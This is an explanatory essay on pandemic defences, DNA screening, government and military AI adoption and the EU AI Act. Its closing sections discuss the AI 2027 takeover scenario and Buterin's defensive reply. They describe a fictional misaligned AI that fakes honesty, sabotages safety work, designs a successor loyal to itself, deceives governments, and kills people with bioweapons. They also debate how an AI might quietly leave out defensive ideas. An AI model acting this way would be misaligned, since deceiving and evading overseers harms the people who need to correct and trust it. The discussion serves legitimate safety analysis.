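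### Masks and early warning

Masks are easier to prepare in advance because they keep for years in a warehouse and need no installation. They also protect people at home and on buses, where filters may be missing. But somebody has to buy them before they seem necessary. In March 2020, the American national stockpile held roughly 1% of the 3.5 billion masks that health officials thought the country might need in a severe year-long pandemic.

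Early detection makes every other defence more effective. In the example with an R0 of 3 and five days between rounds, an outbreak found 15 days earlier has one twenty-seventh as many new cases per round. Sewage is a convenient place to look because it includes waste from people who have not seen a doctor. The US has monitored sewage nationally since 2020, but mainly for viruses that are already on a list. Buterin points out that the usual test, PCR, works by copying a known genetic sequence, so it can't find a virus that nobody has described. To find one, a laboratory has to sequence all the genetic material in the sample and look for anything new. Programmes that do this cover far fewer places.

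AI is well suited to picking out an unfamiliar virus from huge numbers of genetic fragments. But people still have to collect the samples, laboratories have to process them, and health agencies have to decide how to respond to warnings that may be false. According to IPPS's own release, the outbreaks of 2025, including mpox, Ebola and measles, exposed persistent weaknesses in detection, coordination and access.

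The measles outbreaks also show that even good technology can achieve little without consent. Measles vaccines are cheap and very effective, and have existed since the 1960s, but the disease came back where too many people had refused the vaccine or never been offered it. Some of Buterin's measures, such as air filters, would avoid this problem because they protect even people who have no opinion about them. Quarantine and anything that changes people's immune systems would still face it.

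### Could AI also speed up installation?

The US has about 5.9 million commercial buildings. If 10,000 crews each equipped one building with lamps and filters every working day, they would need 590 working days, or more than two years, to finish, not counting homes. Ten times as many crews could finish in three months, but the extra crews would need training, and factories would have to supply the lamps and filters ten times as fast.

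Buterin replies that the AI 2027 scenario assumes far greater physical powers than fitting out buildings would take. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects AI to transform attack but not defence, though it assumes a hostile AI would let people build these defences. It is less reassuring about human attackers, who might get useful advice from a chatbot years before robots can refit buildings.

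Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, was sceptical of the essay. In the discussion under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), he observed that even Covid-19 had not led to "massive investment in fast preemptive defenses". The record since then mostly supports this. Far-UVC trials lack a sponsor, and funding for pandemic research has fallen. The lamps, filters and masks already exist, so waiting for better AI doesn't explain why so few buildings have them.

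Tom Davidson was more hopeful in the same discussion. Davidson argued that it wouldn't matter much if the AI helping defenders was six months behind the best one, because any large physical roll-out takes years. That is true of installation, but a six-month delay could matter a great deal for vaccine design.

### What holds attackers back

Friction also slows attackers, much more in biology than in software. A hacker can try an attack thousands of times an hour. A biological attacker needs equipment, materials and practical skill, and each failure may set them back by weeks. If attackers need years to succeed, even slow defenders may finish preparing in time.

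In their chapter on biological and chemical risks, Bengio and colleagues stress that AI's effect on risk is uncertain, partly because law and secrecy make it hard to study. They don't say whether AI favours attackers or defenders. There are good arguments on both sides. An attacker needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to protect many buildings and give out many vaccine doses. But a general defence like clean air works against many diseases, unlike a software patch, which fixes one flaw.

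AI models can already provide much of the knowledge needed for laboratory work with viruses. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Specialised biological AI tools have had less attention, and only 3% of the 375 tools in one survey had any safeguards.

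*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial of whether such knowledge turns into practical ability. The 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, were given eight weeks to teach themselves a demanding series of standard laboratory tasks, chosen as a safe substitute for more dangerous work. Half could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with some safeguards turned off, while the others had only the internet.

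Four of the 77 people with AI finished the main series (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Too few people finished for the trial to detect a moderate effect on this measure. Pooling the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model.

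This is real evidence of friction, since models that scored very well on written tests gave novices only modest help at the bench. It is weaker evidence about the present, because the models are now well over a year old and people have had more practice at using AI. Novices struggled partly because the models often got technical details wrong, which better models may not do. The need for practical laboratory skill is more likely to last. Tests on computers can't measure that need, and this limits what we can learn from studies such as *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which gave 57 novices written, programming and other computer-based tasks.

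Earlier trials had mixed results. Bengio and colleagues describe one in which AI without safeguards helped substantially with harmless tasks that stand in for weapons work, and older ones in which AI made little or no difference. The older trials were small and used weaker models.

Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, argued in an interview with Rob Wiblin that the field has focused too much on them and invested too little in defence. Trained biologists already have the practical skill that the novices lacked, so the friction that Hong and colleagues measured would hardly slow them down. There are far fewer trained biologists than novices, and very few of them would want to cause a pandemic. But it takes only one person to cause one, so the average novice's failure is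 only partly reassuring.

### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists often order synthetic DNA from specialist companies instead of making it themselves. These companies can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Screening requires a limited number of companies to take part, while clean air requires action from millions of building owners. Most customers would barely notice the checks.

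Nucleic acid screening has developed slowly in the United States, over about 20 years. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the first screening software, which companies could use voluntarily, to the mid-2000s. The US government issued a framework for screening in 2024. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Senator Ossoff (2026) complained in a letter that it was still unclear whether they had done so.

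The new US policy on DNA screening came out on 5 November 2026 and will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers and report suspicious orders. Under the policy, new benchtop machines that make DNA will also have to block any job that verified software has not approved. Researchers who break the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years, and their whole institution may suffer too.

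Privately funded laboratories are exempt from the policy. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and can undercut those that do. A later administration could also revoke the policy.

王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays American experts' reactions, gathered by the journal Science, to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that many older benchtop machines remain in use and that screening is only one defence among many. Gronvall would also put more money into vaccines and hospitals.

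As with patching, an attacker can look for the company with the weakest screening. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen their orders and nine in ten of these would recognise a dangerous one. A buyer who picked a supplier at random would fail 72% of the time, but one who knew which suppliers didn't screen would never fail. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, therefore want screening policies to leave bad actors unsure which suppliers might let an order through. Their targets for 2030 also include screening by more than 80% of suppliers and low costs for legitimate customers.

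Screening software will have to improve as well, because AI can design sequences that are not on any list. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a possible partial answer from Google DeepMind, a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins that suppliers could use to identify where a design came from. It is still a proof of concept, and it would not help with designs from tools that leave out the mark.

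Foreign suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids are another gap in screening, though perhaps a smaller one than it seems. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that if companies must screen orders to sell to Americans, many may screen orders from every country, even without a treaty. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

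Unusually, the companies that would have to follow a stricter law are asking for one. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter signed by leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which would make rules compulsory, went to committee in January 2026, and the House has a similar bill. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills, pass the result early in its next session and give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules. On that schedule, rules for every American supplier would arrive in 2028 at the earliest.

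## Governments and armed forces as adopters

Slow government protects the public from some AI risks and exposes it to others. A government that takes 20 years to make DNA screening compulsory may also take a long time to give AI any real power. Its welfare office won't soon let an AI decide who has committed fraud, but its regulators may not understand the models they are supposed to oversee.

The AI Futures Project expects politicians, their staff and the armed forces to adopt AI quickly. The evidence supports this for the American military and for senior officials, but much less for the civilian agencies that would have to regulate AI or defend against it.

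### How many officials use AI

The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The figure appears to come from a June 2024 survey of 445 senior officials and managers by the consulting firm EY (2024). Among the 90 who worked for the federal government, the share was 64%, but with so few respondents the true figure could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

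Surveys that include ordinary staff find less use. Gallup results reported in Makridis's *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* show that 21% of public-sector employees used AI at least several times a week in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 25% in the private sector. Including occasional users, the public sector was slightly ahead, by 43% to 41%. But a larger share of government jobs are desk jobs, which suit AI, so government probably lags the private sector in comparable jobs. Only 37% of public employees said their organisation had a clear AI strategy, compared with 53% of private ones.

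Surveys can exaggerate how much government staff use AI. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology and manages buildings for other agencies, studied its staff's use of an in-house chatbot in mid-2025. About 24% of staff had tried it and 2% used it at least daily. Among those who answered the agency's survey, the figures were 38% and 14%. Staff who like AI seem to have been much more willing to respond. Some staff preferred other AI tools, so the 2% understates staff's total use of AI.

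The same problem may affect a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, in which six in ten said they used AI every day. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026), 27% said AI informs their view of an issue, up from 17% in 2025. Even a few such users could matter. In April 2025, news outlets suggested AI had helped set President Trump's tariffs, because popular chatbots recommended the same odd formula. The government denied it. If an aide did get the formula from a chatbot, one conversation would have been enough, and it would barely change any measure of hours spent using AI.

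Agencies have been slower to build AI into their work. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 710 reported uses of AI in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025. Clearer reporting rules explain part of the rise, and the count leaves out the Defense Department. Of the projects whose stage agencies reported, nearly 60% were still pilots or had not yet reached the pilot stage. Large agencies reported an average of 211 uses each, while small agencies averaged five.

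### What delays a civilian agency

The first obstacle is the federal budget cycle, which begins about a year and a half before the fiscal year starts in October. An official who thinks of a good use for AI in December 2026 has already missed the start of planning for the year that begins in October 2027. The next budget the official can plan for from the start takes effect in October 2028, 22 months away, and the official has to guess now what AI will cost and be able to do by then.

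A central fund for modernising technology can provide money sooner. It has supported more than 60 projects in 34 agencies, but the applications are long and agencies are usually expected to repay the money. The fund's legal authority also lapsed for two months before Congress renewed it.

The agency then has to buy the product under federal purchasing rules and get security approval for it. Cloud services go through FedRAMP, a programme that examines a large package of evidence at the start. The agency must also grant an "authorisation to operate" after assessing the system at a single point, and a major change normally triggers another assessment. This process works for software that changes every few years, but an AI company may replace its model several times in one year.

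Improving the system after launch can be slow as well. An agency that wants to survey the public about a new AI service may first need approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a law meant to protect people from needless government forms. Approval takes six to nine months.

Agencies also lack people who can judge what they are buying. Between the start of 2025 and Brookings' report in April 2026, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. Pay is lower than in industry, and security clearances take time. The workforce cuts of 2025 probably removed some recently hired experts, because staff on probation are easier to dismiss. Many agencies still have old computer systems, and some of their records exist only on paper.

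These delays overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total. An agency can also use money it already has, or buy through government-wide contracts that GSA has negotiated. But a better model removes few of these obstacles, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that each stage of diffusion has its own speed limit. MeriTalk's *Feds Struggle to Scale AI Amid Legacy Tech, Skills Gaps, Survey Finds* reports that in EY's 2026 survey, 92% of federal leaders called AI critical for efficiency, but only half had more than one fully deployed project.

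### What the Pentagon shortened

The armed forces used to face similar delays. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) reports that Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available on the government's top-secret cloud.

On 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, ordered its AI office to get new models to the military within 30 days of public release. The order also created a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably an AI does what its users and developers intend.

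| Step | Usual obstacle | Change in the January memo |
|---|---|---|
| Budgeting | Planning starts 18 months ahead | Extra money from a 2025 law and a more flexible reserve |
| Buying | Purchasing rules suit products that rarely change | Fast delivery of new models becomes a main test for suppliers |
| Security approval | Major changes trigger another review | Faster acceptance of approvals granted elsewhere in the department |
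| Access to data | Offices can refuse to share | Offices must justify a refusal within seven days |
| Hiring | Low pay and slow recruitment | Special hiring and pay powers |

Hegseth did this without declaring an emergency. The memo treats competition with rival countries as a reason to act as if the United States were at war. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth calling barriers in testing, contracting and security approval "operational risks". The order could not change laws or Congress's budget timetable.

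The military has not moved as fast as the order suggests. The department launched its AI platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said that other models would follow soon. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that those two models arrived on 31 August 2026, almost nine months later. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) attributes part of the wait to months of security testing. Adding a new supplier is harder than updating a model from an approved one, so later updates may take closer to 30 days. The wait was still only half as long as GPT-4's, though GPT-4 was for a more secret network.

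Anthropic's Claude never reached the platform. The company wanted its contract to forbid mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the right to any lawful use. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and told staff to remove the company's products from national security systems. In August, a federal judge called the Pentagon's actions "illegal and baseless". The Pentagon gave up one of the strongest available models because it would not accept limits on how it used the model, and purchasing rules had little to do with the delay.

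### From 80,000 military users to 1.7 million

In the summer of 2025, the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, this did not happen until late 2026. Even if fully spent, the money would be about 0.1% of a year's defence budget, so the contracts are better evidence of the military's intentions than of its actual use of AI.

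Use of generative AI grew quickly once staff had a platform. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official who said that about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when the second Trump administration began in January 2025. By September 2026, 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, and about 500,000 seemed to use it nearly every day. These figures are rough, since *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published the same week, reports more users in a single week than the 1.7 million the official said had ever used the platform.

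By Harper's figures, about 17% of the department's personnel use AI almost daily, close to Gallup's 16% for all American employees. In 20 months, a bureaucracy of 3 million people went from very little use to about the national average. This is much faster than governments' reputation for slowness suggests, but it doesn't put the military as a whole ahead of ordinary offices. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, also warned that the department lacked the computing power to put AI into everything.

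Most of this use is probably low-stakes. GenAI.mil runs on a network for sensitive but unclassified information, and the Pentagon says its version of ChatGPT will help with planning, policy, logistics and administration. A typical task might be filling in a travel form. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that organisations will try AI on minor work first.

Some military users rely on AI for much more than paperwork. More than 100,000 people use the Maven Smart System, which combines battlefield data and helps commanders choose targets. According to Wall Street Journal reports cited by Brookings, the military used Claude to help with the January 2026 operation in Venezuela that captured Nicolás Maduro. The public doesn't know what Claude did there, and it may only have summarised documents. Still, the military seems to have used a commercial chatbot's model in one of its riskiest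 operations of the year, before most of its staff had AI at work. As with private firms, the average user would have been a poor guide to what the fastest adopters were doing.

### Forethought's adoption gap

In *The AI Adoption Gap*, a paper for the research group Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) argues that slow AI adoption by the US government is itself dangerous. Much of the argument concerns civilian agencies. Vaintrob notes that the Defense Department accounts for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts, so the parts of government that might regulate AI have bought comparatively little of it.

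A constant lag becomes more serious as AI progress speeds up. AISI found that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a current model can handle tasks about 14 times as long as those an agency can automate with an 18-month-old model. With a 30-day lag, the current model's tasks would be only about 16% longer. If the doubling time halved, the same 18-month lag would leave the agency with a gap of about 200-fold.

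Vaintrob thinks that such a gap could leave the government unable to oversee AI companies. Suppose a lab uses thousands of AI agents to write code and run experiments, and sends a regulator 50,000 pages of records. Ten inspectors who each read 100 pages a day would need 50 working days, and the lab might have replaced the model by then. With good AI tools, they could search the records in hours. A regulator that had neither such tools nor its own experts would have to rely on the lab's summary. Agencies already rely heavily on contractors, who helped develop 72% of the fully deployed federal AI systems for which Brookings found such information.

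The gap could also shift power within government. An office that uses AI well can handle more work and gradually take on more responsibility, while the people who are supposed to check it fall behind. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes a small example. Congress demands such reports partly to supervise the Pentagon, but if AI lets officials produce them in minutes, it may get more pages without learning more.

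Vaintrob also worries that an agency that adopts AI too slowly now may adopt it too hastily later. After a large cyberattack or a visible failure, leaders might order agencies to automate at once, with little time for testing or training their own experts. By then, AI would be more capable and more dangerous to deploy carelessly, and the government might have fewer suppliers to choose from. The Pentagon's January memo resembles such an order in some ways, though rivalry prompted it rather than a disaster.

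Vaintrob would therefore start now with measures that help both speed and safety, such as hiring technical staff, improving data systems and letting agencies reuse one another's approvals. Teams of outside experts could prepare to join the government in an emergency. They would still need clearances, accounts and permission to change an agency's systems, so preparing them would remove only part of the delay.

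The prediction that government would fall further behind looks partly wrong so far. Gallup found that frequent use of AI is nearly as common among public-sector employees as among private-sector ones. But Vaintrob was also writing about deeper changes, such as using AI to monitor export controls or test new models, and chatbot use is weak evidence about those.

Adoption has its own dangers, many of which Vaintrob lists. Whoever controls the government's AI could influence its decisions, and other countries might speed up in response. A critical commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *The AI Adoption Gap* asked for a fuller discussion of these downsides, including the government's growing dependence on AI. Dependence could make officials reluctant to restrict their AI suppliers. The Pentagon already has a stake in fast progress, and in September its AI chief dismissed calls for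 a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament".

### When caution is a safeguard

Governments have hurt people badly by automating too soon. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of automated risk scores, and the scandal helped bring down the government in 2021. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used simple averages of people's income to demand repayments that many did not owe. Neither system resembled a modern language model, but the harm came from officials acting on a computer's output without checking it properly, and they might check a better model's output even less.

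A citizen can't easily switch to another tax authority or army, so errors in government are harder to escape than errors in a shop's chatbot. This is a strong reason for caution wherever an AI influences arrests, benefits or the use of force, but it doesn't justify every delay, because a budget process that holds up a dangerous system for 22 months also holds up a tool for translating leaflets for just as long.

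Testing is a better safeguard because agencies can focus it on high-stakes uses. Federal rules already require testing for "high-impact" AI, but Brookings found that agencies left out some required information about how they limit the risks for more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses reported in 2025. The agencies may still have run the tests, but outsiders can't tell.

The category has also narrowed. Under President Biden, it covered AI that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome, while the Trump administration's definition covers AI only if it is the "principal basis" for the outcome. Between 2024 and 2025, agencies moved 32 uses out of the category, including nine in law enforcement, and eight into it. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office now says AI that helps evaluate job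 applicants is unlikely to need the stricter checks. Even if a person formally makes the hiring decision, they may never see an applicant whom the AI ranks 400th.

The same difficulty arises with human control of weapons. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from the US National Defense University, argues that AI is changing who holds authority in war, because it filters the information on which people act. If an AI shows a commander three targets out of 300 and the commander has 20 seconds to approve a strike, the AI has done most of the choosing, even though a human made the decision.

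Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained that agreement. Even if both governments meant it, a commander with 20 seconds to decide could count as "involved".

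### The EU AI Act and the pace of models

Governments usually take longer to regulate companies than to change their own use of AI. The European Union's AI Act is a good test because work on it began before ChatGPT existed. Its most demanding rules cover "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. Companies that supply systems for these uses must manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible.

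The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Under the postponed schedule, the rules start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. The table compares the Act's progress with that of OpenAI's models.

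| Date | Stage of the AI Act | OpenAI's leading model |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the law | GPT-3, from 2020 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal | GPT-4 |
| August 2024 | Law enters into force | GPT-4o, an improved GPT-4 |
| February 2025 | Bans on a few practices take effect | o1, a "thinking" model |
| August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models begin | o3, with GPT-5 following five days later |
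| December 2026 | High-risk rules still a year away | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| December 2027 | Most high-risk rules apply | Unknown |

The whole process takes six years and seven months. OpenAI has released three numbered generations since the proposal, GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-6, and the process has a year left. GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, and GPT-6 was in use about 13 months after GPT-5. If the next gap is also 13 months, a fourth generation will arrive shortly before the high-risk rules take effect. Version numbers are partly marketing, but GPT-6.2 Astra is clearly more capable than GPT-3.

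The EU AI Act is less outdated than this comparison suggests, because its high-risk rules regulate uses of AI. A rule about job applications applies whichever model sorts them. Lawmakers also added duties for general-purpose models, which the 2021 proposal had not covered, and those duties took effect more than two years before the high-risk rules will. AI agents are harder to fit into a list of uses, since the same agent might sort job applications and write software.

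Until December 2027, companies can sell high-risk systems without meeting the law's new requirements, although older laws on privacy and discrimination still apply. Slow legislation therefore delays protection but not necessarily the technology. Some firms may hold back because they don't know what the final rules will require, but the most aggressive ones have little reason to wait.

Lawmakers won't necessarily act faster if AI progress speeds up. Chan and colleagues point out that governments already take years to understand a new technology and work out a response, and that sudden advances could push them into restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce. They also think rapid progress could focus politicians' attention, and that AI forecasting might help them prepare.

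How fast a government can act also depends on whether it is loosening its own rules or imposing new ones on companies. Hegseth needed only a six-page memo to loosen the military's rules, and some of its orders took effect immediately. The United States would normally need an act of Congress to impose new duties on AI companies, including the waiting periods that Amodei proposes.

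## The AI 2027 takeover scenario and Buterin's defensive reply

When hackers and terrorists use AI, the people they threaten can use it to defend themselves. In the AI 2027 scenario, the attacker is the world's most capable AI, and the people it threatens rely on it for protection.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story about how AI might develop, much of it told month by month. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. It has two endings, a "slowdown" in which people keep control of AI and a "race" in which they lose it.

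### The race ending

In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses each AI it builds to speed up research on the next one. By September 2027 it has Agent-4, whose 300,000 copies think about 50 times as fast as people and make a year's worth of progress in AI methods every week. Agent-4 is misaligned because OpenBrain trained it mostly to succeed at difficult tasks. The company also rewarded honesty, but it often couldn't tell an honest answer from one that only looked honest, so Agent-4 learned to look honest.

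OpenBrain's researchers notice that something is wrong. For example, adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some safety work, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage that work. But a Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests.

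By the end of 2027, Agent-5 is advising leading members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders. It then runs a rapid build-up of factories, robots and weapons, while China's AI does the same. In 2029 the two governments agree to replace both AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries to flourish, but the AIs have secretly designed it to serve their own interests. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 silently spreads biological weapons through major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors.

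### What the authors now expect

*AI 2027* is named after the year its authors considered the single most likely for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at nearly every cognitive task. The foreword now explains that their median dates were later, between 2028 and 2035.

At first, progress seemed slower than in the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75% in July. Kokotajlo's median date for when a lab would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones also moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

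In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's work at Anthropic that AI was already speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. They all now think AI that can replace human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. In the scenario, such AI arrives in August 2027, almost three years before the attack. In August 2026, Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. A forecast that changed this much in three months could also change back, especially since METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate.

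### How the scenario gets past friction

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, distinguishes two kinds of bottleneck in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. A shortage of chips slows AI research, while regulations and the time it takes to build factories slow the use of AI in the economy. The scenario does allow for the chip shortage. Agent-4's copies do as much thinking as 15 million people, but they speed up research only about 50-fold because they have to wait for experiments.

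In AI 2027, Agent-5 gets past regulations and slow construction without changing the whole economy. The American and Chinese governments set up special economic zones, where they waive red tape and let AI plan production. High pay attracts workers, and Agent-5 directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, so construction can begin before there are many robots. The workers convert existing factories, much as car makers switched to making planes and tanks in the Second World War. By the end of 2028, the zones are producing a million robots a month. Friction persists outside the zones. For example, the American drug regulator still reviews new medicines very slowly.

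AI 2027 argues that a self-sufficient robot economy could double in size in about a year, partly because a car factory already makes its own weight in cars in less time than that. If robot production doubled each year after 2028, the zones would make about 30 million more robots by mid-2030, or one for every 270 people. The biological attack causes most of the deaths in the scenario, so the AI presumably needs the robots mainly to run power stations, mines and factories afterward.

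Friction could protect people most here, because an AI that still depends on human workers can't kill them without losing its own electricity supply. Each year's delay in making robots would therefore postpone the earliest possible attack by about a year. In the scenario, people give up this protection voluntarily. Agent-5 tells American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Officials believe Agent-5 because its advice has been excellent so far. Governments could plausibly behave like this, since Hegseth has already waived military rules to keep up with rival countries. But the Pentagon still needed almost nine months to add two more chatbots to its AI platform, and building factories is harder than adding chatbots.

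### Buterin's objection

Vitalik Buterin replied to the scenario in July 2025, and Kokotajlo posted the reply on LessWrong for discussion. Buterin's programme of defensive acceleration, d/acc, includes inventing protective technology. According to Bitcoinist, he describes the programme as "decentralized and democratic" and also wants strong rules on liability and safety.

Buterin expects slower progress than AI 2027 predicts, but accepts its timetable for the sake of argument. He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. AI 2027 also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and he argues that technology this advanced should make people much harder to kill.

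A million robots, working in crews of ten that each refit one building a day, could put germicidal lamps and air filters in all 5.9 million American commercial buildings in 59 working days. Buterin thinks such measures, together with rapid testing, could stop every existing airborne disease. Routine genetic sequencing would probably also reveal a germ that was spreading quietly, even one that was harmless until a second ingredient activated it. He admits that these defences would not stop mosquito-sized drones or "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules, but he doubts that either could give the AI a sudden, clean victory.

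### Three preconditions for defence

Buterin's defences can save more than a few enthusiasts only if three conditions hold:

1. Local authorities, whether human or AI, control physical security, and Consensus-1 does not control them all.
2. Consensus-1 can't hack every country's or city's defences and disable them immediately.
3. Consensus-1 doesn't control public information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

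Buterin thinks control could end up either local or centralized. Some countries have a single national police command, while others have many separate forces. Governments could all come to depend on one supplier, such as the data company Palantir, or they could choose locally developed and open-source systems. Kokotajlo replies that local control would not be enough, because even if France's power grid resisted hacking, France would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies. Local control therefore has to include the American and Chinese armed forces, and the AI must not already command them.

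On hacking, Buterin expects defenders to win eventually because developers can find flaws before they release their software. He would also design critical chips so that buyers could check them for tampering. He argues that if millions of copies of a superintelligent AI couldn't produce secure code, superintelligence would be much weaker than AI 2027 assumes. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks secure software is impossible, but a misaligned AI might be able to write secure code and still leave a flaw for itself.

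The condition about public information depends on how persuasive AI is, which researchers have begun to measure.

### Why a defence that would probably fail might still deter

Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure could discourage an AI from launching a biological attack if it already held a powerful position. He doesn't claim that people would win a biological war against a superintelligence.

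Suppose the AI values total victory at 1, a failed attack at 0, and carrying on peacefully at v. It gains by attacking only if its chance of success is greater than v. If it already expects to get 90% of what it wants without attacking, v is 0.9. Defences that cut its chance of success from 99% to 80% would then deter it, even though an attack would still succeed four times out of five.

Deterrence is much weaker against an AI that expects people to shut it down. If v is 0.2, an attack with an 80% chance of success is well worth the risk to the AI. Deterrence therefore works best on an AI that already has most of what it wants, so people might survive but control very little. A patient AI could also weaken the defences before attacking. In the scenario, Consensus-1 waits unusually long because its chance of success keeps rising.

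Kokotajlo accepts part of Buterin's argument. He suspects that a real conflict would be messier than the clean strike in the story, which he and his coauthors kept simple partly to save words. But he still expects the AI to win, because it would be more skilled and in a stronger position.

### Who would build the defences?

Buterin wants the world's second-strongest AI to install defences against the strongest. Kokotajlo's main reply is that no suitable AI exists in the race ending, because nobody has learned to make AI loyal to anyone and he imagines that by 2028 the leading companies have bought, joined or crushed their competitors. The misaligned AI or its copies would have to build the defences, so Abram Demski, another commenter, adds that these AIs could fail to develop technology that would block a takeover, or produce a poor version of it.

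This argument is convincing if power is already that concentrated, but weaker if people still have independent experts and some control over the AI. Tom Davidson suggests that OpenBrain's staff could ask an AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for a separate list. If the AI left out an excellent idea the experts had found, the staff would have evidence that it was holding back, and could train it not to.

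Kokotajlo doubts that an AI's neglect of defensive projects would look suspicious. He argues that OpenAI could do much more to limit its own power, but people don't agree that its failure to do so proves bad intentions. An AI could loudly support many defensive projects while leaving out the few that would stop it.

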